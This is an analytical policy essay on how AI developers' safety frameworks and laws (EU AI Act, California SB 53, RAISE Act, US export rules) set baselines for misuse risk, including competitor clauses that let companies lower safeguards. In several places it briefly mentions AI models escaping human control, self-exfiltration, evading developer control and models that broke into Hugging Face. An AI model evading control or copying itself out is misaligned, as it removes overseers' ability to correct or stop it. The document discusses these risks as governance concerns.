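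For catastrophes caused by loss of control, the fixed baseline is close to zero, because a world before AI has people who try to make weapons but no AI systems that escape human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes an exception for loss-of-control scenarios for this reason, and Koessler and colleagues limit their preference for marginal risk to dangers that exist without AI. With a fixed baseline this low, the increase over a world without AI is the absolute risk, whereas a moving baseline counts only the latest addition to it.

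### What a railway rule does differently

Railway engineers in France also compare new systems with existing ones. Under their rule, which has spread into European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule is called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). It differs from the moving thresholds in AI safety frameworks in three respects, although Ziosi and colleagues present it as a similar approach.

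GAMAB allows no increase. It would have blocked the first release in the invented series, because that release raised the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Risk accumulates in the table because developers combine a moving baseline with a tolerance for small increases. A moving baseline with zero tolerance would prevent that, as long as everyone followed it and could measure the differences.

A new train also usually replaces an old one, so passengers exchange one risk for another. But a new AI model joins those already available, and people can keep using an open-weight model after its successors arrive.

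Finally, the railway baseline tightens as engineering improves, because the comparison is with the safest established practice. The models that give attackers the most help set the moving baseline for AI misuse, so that baseline loosens whenever someone releases a more dangerous model. Suppose a careless developer publishes an unprotected model that raises a novice's chance to 8%. A rule of "no worse than what exists" would then let every other developer release models that raise it to 8% too.

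Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. Aviation regulators also set limits that do not depend on other companies. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers cannot yet copy this approach with confidence because estimates of the total risk from AI are still unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues stress. A fixed baseline is a partial substitute. Testers can measure risk against it as the difference between two groups, and this difference rises in step with the absolute risk as long as the risk without AI stays constant.

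### Objections to a fixed baseline

The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raises a novice's chance of success without AI from 1% in 2023 to 2% today, and a new model raises it to 4%. Measured from 2023, the increase is 3 points and the model crosses the threshold, even though AI accounts for only 2 of those points.

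This objection applies to baselines tied to a date, such as OpenAI's, which uses the tools of 2021. It is weaker against a baseline that excludes recent AI but keeps everything else up to date. Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI could be read this way. A developer could then measure today's novice with today's equipment and no AI, and would correctly find an increase of 2 points.

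A world without recent AI becomes harder to observe as AI spreads. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviews. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) likewise uses a baseline in which attackers make no significant use of AI, in cases such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. As more criminals adopt AI, recent records will increasingly describe AI-assisted attacks, so researchers will have to rely more on old records, which may be stale in the way the Forum fears, or on experts' guesses about a world that no longer exists. Researchers who run uplift trials similarly have difficulty finding a comparison group that doesn't use AI.

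A fixed threshold can also stop distinguishing between models. In the invented series, every release from the third onwards crosses it, so the result alone does not separate a model that gives novices a 4% chance from one that gives them 11%. The threshold also catches a later model that only matches the others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes treating the added risk of an open-weight model as minimal if the model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, and reserving the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. It cautions that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, because people can retrain the model later and weaken its protections.

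Supporters of a fixed baseline can answer part of this by setting several thresholds. The tenth release in the table would reach a second threshold at 10 points, which could require much stronger safeguards. But safeguards cost money and sometimes block honest users, as Anthropic accepted when it introduced ASL-3. If a new model adds nothing to what an unprotected public model already offers, its safeguards burden its users and may do very little for the public.

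The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed baseline doesn't measure how much risk one developer can still prevent. Suppose all ten models in the table are in use without safeguards, and novices always choose the most capable one. If the tenth developer withdraws its model, the chance of success falls from 11% to 10%. If the fifth developer withdraws instead, the chance stays at 11%. Yet the fixed baseline assigns 10 points to the tenth model and 5 to the fifth. The moving baseline better measures the effect of withdrawing a model, as long as attackers would switch to another one.

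The answer changes if developers act together. If the third to tenth models are closed and all eight developers withdraw them or protect them effectively, the chance falls from 11% to 3%. That is a drop of 8 percentage points, whereas eight separate calculations would have found a combined benefit of 1 point, all of it from the tenth developer. A government deciding on a rule for the whole industry needs the larger figure, as does a group of companies that could agree on common safeguards. Alaga and Chen's recommendation that developers prepare to reduce the total risk makes most sense as a call for such arrangements.

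Without such an arrangement, a developer that keeps to a fixed baseline may pay for safeguards while novices use its rivals' models instead. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that companies could keep this up without industry-wide or international standards. It suggests that each developer could commit to being at least as strict as current practice across the industry, and share enough information about its safeguards for others to do the same. That would discourage companies from undercutting each other, but it would not bring the chance of success back down from 11%, because a company could meet the commitment by matching its rivals' existing safeguards.

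## Company policies that let safeguards drop when a competitor has weaker ones

Under an intermediate view, a developer judges its model against a fixed capability threshold, whatever other companies release. But it may lower the safeguards that the threshold requires once another developer has released a comparable model without them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written competitor clauses of this kind. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, traced the wording in October 2025. By then thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The other three of these six, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, put the comparison into their thresholds.

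### Anthropic's clause, 2023 to 2026

Under the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help stop it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. The exception covered a case in which Anthropic might need a more capable model to defend against someone else's, not one in which its safeguards were wasted because a competitor had weaker ones.

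The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy contained a much broader clause, which the company kept in May 2025. It applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to reduce that risk through regulation.

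Until it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

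Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix remained in version 3.1 (April), whose changes Anthropic described as minor, and in version 3.4 (July).

An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee wrote that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The employee also accepted that readers could easily take the policy as a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The earlier wording only partly supports the claim about the warning. The 2024 clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed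 a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, whereas in 2026 Anthropic withdrew the pledge to pause because of competition in general.

### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025 under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another leading developer has developed or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

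- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI gave the avoidance of "a race to the bottom on safety" as its reason for the last condition.

OpenAI's clause covers Critical models, for which the company had otherwise promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, but they must still be stronger than the rival's. This is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggests in its report that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

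In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face and Astra had come close to the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI used milder wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as deployment. The announcement does not mention the competitor clause.

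In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, it cited the existing framework. It was still using the same levels on 5 November, when it released a specialised security model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor framework by then, so the 2025 clause probably still stands.

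### Google DeepMind's narrower version

Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Read literally, this condition applied to the whole framework.

DeepMind removed the sentence in the September 2025 version of its policy, the latest when Williams and colleagues wrote. It kept a narrower clause about security, meaning the protection of a model's weights against theft. DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

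The table compares the clauses as they stood in 2025.

| | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other model | Past a threshold, or about to be | Developed or released at High or Critical | Publicly available, with similar capabilities |
| What may drop | Required safeguards | Safeguards in the same area of capability | Security levels |
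| Limit on the drop | None stated | Must stay above the other developer's level | None stated |
| Public duties | Acknowledge overall risk and press for US regulation | Acknowledge the change and share supporting information | None stated |

Only DeepMind's clause requires the competitor's model to be publicly available. Anthropic's could apply before a competitor had finished its model, and OpenAI's could apply to a model that the competitor had never released. In those cases a novice could not switch to the competitor's model, so the usual argument for lowering safeguards fails. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should then prevent it from lowering its safeguards, provided the company applies the condition carefully.

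DeepMind's clause also fits the argument better because it concerns people who steal model weights. Someone able to steal weights from a large company probably knows which other models are as good and less well guarded, and can simply download any that are open-weight. A novice is much less likely to know about these alternatives.

### Two baselines in one policy

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for its biological threshold and a moving one for safeguards. The threshold uses a 2021 baseline, so a rival's release cannot remove an OpenAI model's "High" classification. OpenAI kept this baseline in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it uses to comply with Californian and European rules.

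This arrangement addresses one objection to a fixed baseline, that it doesn't measure how much harm a single developer can still prevent. The threshold measures the whole increase in risk since 2021, while the Safety Advisory Group can consider other models when it decides whether the planned safeguards are good enough.

Under OpenAI's framework, a rival's model can affect that decision in two ways, and only one is subject to the conditions listed above. Under the competitor clause, OpenAI lowers the level of safeguards it requires and must announce that it has done so. But the group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" in its ordinary review of any model that has crossed a threshold. It could conclude that modest safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk because so much risk already exists. In that case, the framework does not require OpenAI to rigorously confirm the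 rival's capabilities or to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so outsiders might still learn that other models had influenced the decision.

The exception may also apply more often over time. If someone publishes an open-weight model that exceeds the High threshold and has no effective safeguards, nobody can recall it, so the situation described in the competitor clause will exist from then on. Every later OpenAI model in that area will also cross the fixed threshold, and the company could consider lowering its safeguards for each one, limited only by the conditions in the clause.

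### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues do not object to marginal risk as such, which they call sensible in general. Their policy brief, which did not go through formal peer review, is about comparisons with competitors. Before lowering its safeguards, they argue, a company would have to establish that:

1. the other model has crossed a capability threshold;
2. the other model lacks equivalent safeguards;
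3. lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

The companies' frameworks do not explain how they would do any of this.

Companies struggle to judge which capability level their own models have reached, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A company assessing a rival's model often has less evidence, because published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

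A rival's rating of its own model as dangerous is poor evidence that the model is dangerous, because the rating may be precautionary, as OpenAI's was for ChatGPT agent. Such caution makes sense when a developer is deciding whether to protect its own model. But if a competitor took the rating as proof that a dangerous model was already in use and relaxed its own safeguards, OpenAI's caution would have made another company less careful. To avoid this, a developer should treat its own model as dangerous unless it can rule that out, and treat a rival's as dangerous only if it can show that it is.

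Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. Companies keep some of them confidential, and someone testing a model may notice its refusals but miss other measures. Two developers can also get the same protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be able to compare them reliably with a competitor's.

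InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a later proposal for common safety standards by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI said it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It had reason to stress this uncertainty because it was arguing for shared rules. Still, a company that did not know its competitors' standards could hardly "rigorously confirm" that a closed competitor's safeguards were weaker.

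Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm, and the case for lowering safeguards is weakest for loss of control. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double that probability, and escaped models might exchange code or strategies. OpenAI's clause still covers every category the company tracks, including AI's ability to speed up AI research, where part of the danger comes from the model itself.

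The companies also haven't put numbers on how much added risk their policies allow. Anthropic's clause applied only if the increase in risk was "small", and OpenAI's applies only if there is no "meaningful" increase. A company would also have to work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, before the increase became too large.

A chain of judgements like this can easily fail. If a company got each of the three right 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A company that overrates its rival's safeguards keeps its own higher than it needs to, which doesn't harm the public. But a company that underrates them saves money and effort while others bear the risk. Williams and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push companies towards underrating their rivals' safeguards.

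### Whether "more protective" prevents a race

Even if assessments were perfect, the least careful developer would set the standard for all the others if every company could compare itself with its competitors. Williams and colleagues describe how a single defector could set off a rapid decline, as other companies lower their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage. They also describe a slower decline, in which many small reductions add up unnoticed, much as risk accumulates under a moving baseline.

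The first company to release a model with weaker safeguards need not be reckless. Meta's 2025 framework allowed the company to consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. A competitor could then treat a model released this way as a reason to relax its own safeguards, without weighing those benefits itself.

Companies also have reasons to keep strong safeguards. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect it after an accident. Whether these benefits outweigh the savings from weaker safeguards probably varies by company.

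OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer addresses the race directly, and invented figures can show how much it achieves. Suppose a novice succeeds at making a weapon 1% of the time without AI and 5% of the time with either OpenAI's model or an equally capable rival that has no safeguards. All novices try OpenAI's model first. Those whom its safeguards stop either switch to the rival or carry on without AI. If the safeguards stop a share *p* of novices, and a share *s* of those switch, the percentage who succeed is:

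*5 − 4 × p × (1 − s)*

The table shows the number of successes among 1,000 novices.

| Share stopped by OpenAI's safeguards | Successes if all of those stopped switch | Successes if half of them switch |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 31 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 10% | 50 | 48 |
| None (same as the rival) | 50 | 50 |

OpenAI would be more protective than its rival, which has no safeguards, in every row but the last. It could therefore weaken its own safeguards until they stopped 10% of novices instead of 95%, and still keep this promise. If half of the novices would switch, that change would lead to 17 more successes per 1,000.

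The condition about overall risk therefore has to be the main limit on lowering safeguards. In the second column, weaker safeguards make no difference, so OpenAI could lower them. In the third column, they add 1.7 percentage points, and OpenAI has not said how large an increase counts as "meaningful". If it used the 3-point threshold from the earlier invented example, both weakening the safeguards and removing them altogether, which adds 1.9 points, would meet the condition.

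The promise has some value when several companies make it, because companies that keep it can't push each other's safeguards down step by step. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 60% of novices and another's stop 50%. The first may lower its safeguards to just above 50%, but the second cannot cite the first as a reason to lower its own, because it is already the less protective of the two. But Anthropic's clause of 2024 and 2025 contained no such promise, and neither does DeepMind's. A company with a clause like theirs could let its safeguards fall below OpenAI's, and OpenAI could then lower its own while remaining slightly more protective.

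OpenAI's wording may also benefit the public if a rival improves its safeguards. The company promised to "keep" its own at a higher level, which suggests that it would have to strengthen them again whenever the rival did.

An outsider would have trouble checking whether one developer's safeguards are stronger than another's. A developer may be ahead on filters and behind on protecting its weights, and no common scale combines the two. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found even OpenAI's own High standard "super vague" because it did not make clear how much assurance would be enough. It also considered the security principles too general for anyone to evaluate the level of security. The comparison is easiest when the rival has no safeguards at all, but a promise to stay more protective than the rival also requires the least in that case.

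### The companies' reply, and the mine owners' defence

The companies answer that safeguards adopted by one developer alone protect very little. DeepMind makes this argument most strongly, writing in September 2025 that its adoption of certain measures would effectively reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

The reply is right about the direction of the effect, but DeepMind's "only if" is too strong. In the table, safeguards that stop 95% of novices still prevent 19 of 50 successes when half of the novices they stop would switch to a rival model with no safeguards. More lives would be safe if the rival had equally good safeguards and novices could not get around both sets, but preventing 19 successes is already a substantial benefit. The safeguards become useless only if everyone they stop switches to an equally capable model.

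A similar reply may not excuse a company in law. Williams and colleagues base this conclusion on the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines. Some courts would hold the mines' owners liable even though no single owner's precautions would have saved him. Because several parties contributed to the same injury, those courts set aside the usual "but-for" test, which makes a defendant liable only if the harm would not have happened without his conduct.

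An AI developer could face a similar claim if several models contributed to harming one person, for instance by producing fake intimate images. Williams and colleagues think the case would be especially strong against a company that had recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor. Such a company could hardly argue that it had no way to foresee the harm. They present this as a risk in principle and do not attempt a full legal analysis.

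OpenAI's condition that it announce when it lowers its safeguards could increase that exposure, because the announcement would create a public record that the company knew of the danger. This gives OpenAI a reason to use the clause sparingly, and it gives any company a reason to prefer a clause that requires no announcement.

The reply is strongest on a point the analogy also shows, which is that all five mine owners together could have protected the worker, and common rules could have required them to. Anthropic recognised this when it promised to press for regulation. OpenAI made a similar case in 2026, in a post covered by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, calling for international standards to solve collective action problems and create "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". According to InfoCom, it argued that common standards would let companies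 continue to develop more capable models without penalising those that took more precautions. Such standards would also provide the shared measure of "more protective" that is currently missing. Until they exist, a company can sincerely support them and still lower its safeguards under its own policy.

### Whether a company has used such a clause

No company is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. Only OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce a change in its safeguards, so the others could have invoked theirs without saying so.

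OpenAI announced stricter safeguards in 2026. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It accepted that these requirements slowed its releases.

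Anthropic weakened a commitment when it revised its policy in February 2026, and an executive gave competitors' progress as part of the reason. Because the company rewrote the policy, it did not have to show that a particular rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Any developer with a voluntary framework can do the same, so the conditions in a competitor clause restrain a company only as long as it chooses to keep them.

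## Which baseline the law uses

A company can't rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite its own safety framework. Lawmakers have also decided how to treat public models, usually in a definition, and their answers differ. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at the level of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. California leaves other AI models out of the comparison. A US export rule of January 2025, which the government soon abandoned, used the strongest open-weight model as its reference point.

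A single case shows the differences. A developer is about to release a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations). It performs exactly as well as an open-weight model that anyone can download. The best closed models are somewhat more capable than either.

### The most advanced models in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against theft. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". In the European Commission's edition of the law, *Article 3* defines these as capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this definition, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

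This is a moving standard, but it has the opposite effect from the moving baselines in company frameworks. The Act covers a model because it equals the leaders, whereas a model that only equals the public ones adds nothing when measured against those baselines.

The leading models also don't have to be public, so a closed model at the top raises the threshold even if no attacker can get hold of it. In the example, the new model matches an open-weight model but trails the best closed ones, so the definition alone might not cover it. If the open-weight model were among the most advanced, the new model would be covered. The Act does not specify how far a model can trail the leader and still count as one of the most advanced.

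Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses training computation as a stand-in. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer in the example used twenty times that amount, so the presumption applies to its model even though it is less capable than the leading models.

The Act therefore uses a fixed number to approximate a standard that changes over time. As developers spend more on training, models well behind the most advanced ones will pass 10²⁵. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for adjusting the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the text as of 27 July 2026.

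### When the frontier has overtaken a model

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. It can contest the presumption by submitting evidence with the notification that its model does not present systemic risks.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will judge that evidence. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase, so officials compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. They look at benchmark scores, measured or forecast, and at how far the training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while it waits for an answer.

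The developer in the example could argue that its model trails the leaders. It would probably have less success arguing that the model adds nothing to what people can already download, because Article 52 calls for reasons based on the model's "specific characteristics", and the existence of an equal public model is not a characteristic of the new one. The Commission accepts safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, but not as grounds for avoiding the classification.

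The date of the comparison can decide whether the Commission counts a model among the most advanced. Developers plan their computation before training begins, so they may have to notify the Commission long before release. Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will score 60 on some test, when the best existing model scores 58. The Commission would count the new model among the most advanced. By release a year later, the best model scores 75 and an open-weight model scores 60. The new model now only equals a public one, but the Commission has classified it by comparison with the models available a year earlier.

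Nothing in these provisions then releases the model automatically. Article 52 lets developers request a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons, but only for models that the Commission has individually designated, not for those covered through the presumption. The developer could still argue from the definition that an overtaken model no longer matches the most advanced ones. But the guidelines tie the comparison to the date of notification and apply the duties throughout the model's life.

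The Commission can also individually designate a model that is behind the frontier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. The criteria include the number of users, so a widely used model could fall under the extra duties even though more capable models exist.

To apply the definition consistently, officials need a way to rank models. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes one based on a varied set of existing benchmarks. The method uses principal components analysis, which condenses many related scores into a few numbers. This ranking would track general ability, so it could miss a model that is unremarkable overall but unusually good at one dangerous task.

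### Two comparisons in the EU's Code of Practice

Classifying a model triggers the duties but does not determine whether its developer may release it. Developers can show that they meet the duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's overview page, *GPAI code of practice*.

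A company that signs the Code may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but the Code sets no baseline for measuring this. The developer in the example could claim that the open-weight model has already lowered any barrier its own model would lower. A regulator could reply that the barrier was much higher before either model existed. The Code is more exact in two other places, where it gives other models a defined role.

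Under Commitment 6, companies must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as for Google DeepMind's competitor clause, since a thief could download the better model instead.

The new model in the example is not exempt, because it is equal to the open-weight model, not inferior to it. This makes the Code stricter than DeepMind's clause, which also covers models that are about equal. But a model only slightly worse than the public one is exempt from all the protections. Commitment 6 contains no margin for measurement error and leaves open what happens if the new model is worse at biology but better at writing code.

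The exemption also removes the Code's security measures against risks other than theft, such as checking training data for tampering and isolating the model so that it cannot copy itself out of the company's systems. A better open-weight model does not prevent sabotage of the weaker, exempt model.

**Similarly safe or safer models.** A company can reduce its work by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. The older model can serve as a reference if:

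- it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
- the company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If it lacks information about the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

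If the new model passes, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report on the model. The company must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and give the AI Office its justification for the comparison.

In the example, the answer depends on how safe the open-weight model is. If it gives novices serious help with weapons and has no effective safeguards, there are good grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so it cannot be a reference, however many people have downloaded it. An equally capable model with good safeguards might qualify, but the new model would need safeguards that kept the risk about as low. The Code therefore lets a developer point to a safe predecessor, but not to an unsafe rival, as a competitor clause would. In that respect the Code resembles the railway rule that compares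 new trains with the best established practice.

The conditions also limit the slow buildup of risk. Suppose a company uses the shortcut for model B because B is only slightly more capable than model A. B has not had the full assessment, so it apparently cannot serve as the reference for a slightly more capable model C. The company must compare C with A or assess C in full. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The first condition is the weakest, because a model already on the market by July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment.

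### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI. The act covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, so it covers the model in the example. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*.

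The baseline is in the definition of "catastrophic risk". The law is concerned with incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of the bill, lists three ways a model could bring one about:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
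- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained AI model, like those behind today's chatbots.

Under the last few words of that exclusion, the new model's instructions do not count towards catastrophic risk if a textbook contains them, but they do count if the only other source is the open-weight model. The developer therefore cannot exclude the risk by showing that a novice could have got the same answer from another model.

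California's baseline therefore excludes AI models but is not tied to a particular year, so a textbook published yesterday counts as an existing source. This avoids the Frontier Model Forum's objection that a baseline tied to a particular year becomes outdated for reasons unrelated to AI.

The exclusion covers only information. A published textbook might contain every fact a novice needs, but it cannot diagnose a failed experiment. That kind of help probably has no equivalent outside AI, so it would count. The exclusion also matters little for a model that attacks computers by itself, because the danger comes from what the model does.

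AI-written text will make this distinction harder to apply. If someone posts instructions from the open-weight model on a website, the developer of the new model could call the website a source other than a foundation model. A regulator could answer that the information still came from one. The wording supports either reading, but the developer's would gradually bring the output of public models back into the baseline.

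SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, disregarded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a "covered model", and only very large models were covered. Unlike SB 53, it would therefore have counted a smaller public chatbot as an existing source.

SB 53 specifies which risks a developer must address, but it does not set a level of risk at which the developer must withhold a model. A company could still publish a framework with a moving threshold or a competitor clause, though that framework would not change the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

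### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". "Unreasonable" does not specify a baseline, so the developer in the example could have argued that releasing its model was reasonable because withholding it would protect nobody. The state could have answered that adding a source of dangerous help is unreasonable whether or not another exists.

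Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that dropped this prohibition and made it much more like California's. Developers are therefore less likely to argue that point with New York over a release, but they still need to know which risks to assess and report.

Under both the amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, the result in the example depends on how the law defines the harm. A definition with California's exclusion would keep the public model out of the baseline. An exclusion for anything "publicly available", without the words about foundation models, would include it. If a law has no exclusion, the developer has to argue that its model did not causally contribute to a risk that already existed. Laws that require similar reports can therefore differ on whether public models count in the baseline.

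### Foreign availability in US export control

Export controls address the narrower question of who abroad may receive a technology. US officials have long had a version of the counterfactual argument for these controls, called foreign availability. If foreign buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere, a US licence requirement costs American sellers business without denying the buyers anything. The Export Administration Regulations set out four elements of foreign availability, which the table applies to the example.

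| Element of foreign availability | The open-weight model in the example |
|---|---|
| Comparable quality | Met, because the two models perform equally |
| Available in fact to the country concerned | Met wherever people can download and run it |
| From a source outside the United States | Met if its developer is Chinese, for instance, but not if it is American |
| Enough supply to make the control ineffective | Met, because people can copy weights without limit |

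The elements of quality and availability correspond to two premises of the general case for counting public models, equal capability and equal access. The element of origin has no counterpart in that case, because where a model comes from makes no difference to a novice using it. Origin matters to the doctrine because the doctrine exists partly to protect American companies from losing sales to foreign ones. American open-weight models fall under a separate rule, which generally exempts published technology and software from the regulations.

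Even after a finding of foreign availability, the president can keep an export control in place for national security, or the government can negotiate with the supplying country to cut off the source. Negotiation works for machine tools, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied similar reasoning to AI in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first US rule to require export licences for model weights. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight one. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have raised the threshold for control.

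The new model in the example would have been exactly as powerful as the open-weight model, not less powerful, so a strict reading would have required a licence. Requiring one would have achieved little, because a foreign government could have downloaded an equal model. Commitment 6 of the EU's Code has the same structure and difficulty with ties. Both provisions are meant to keep weights from capable outsiders, and a moving baseline suits that purpose better than it suits preventing misuse by novices.

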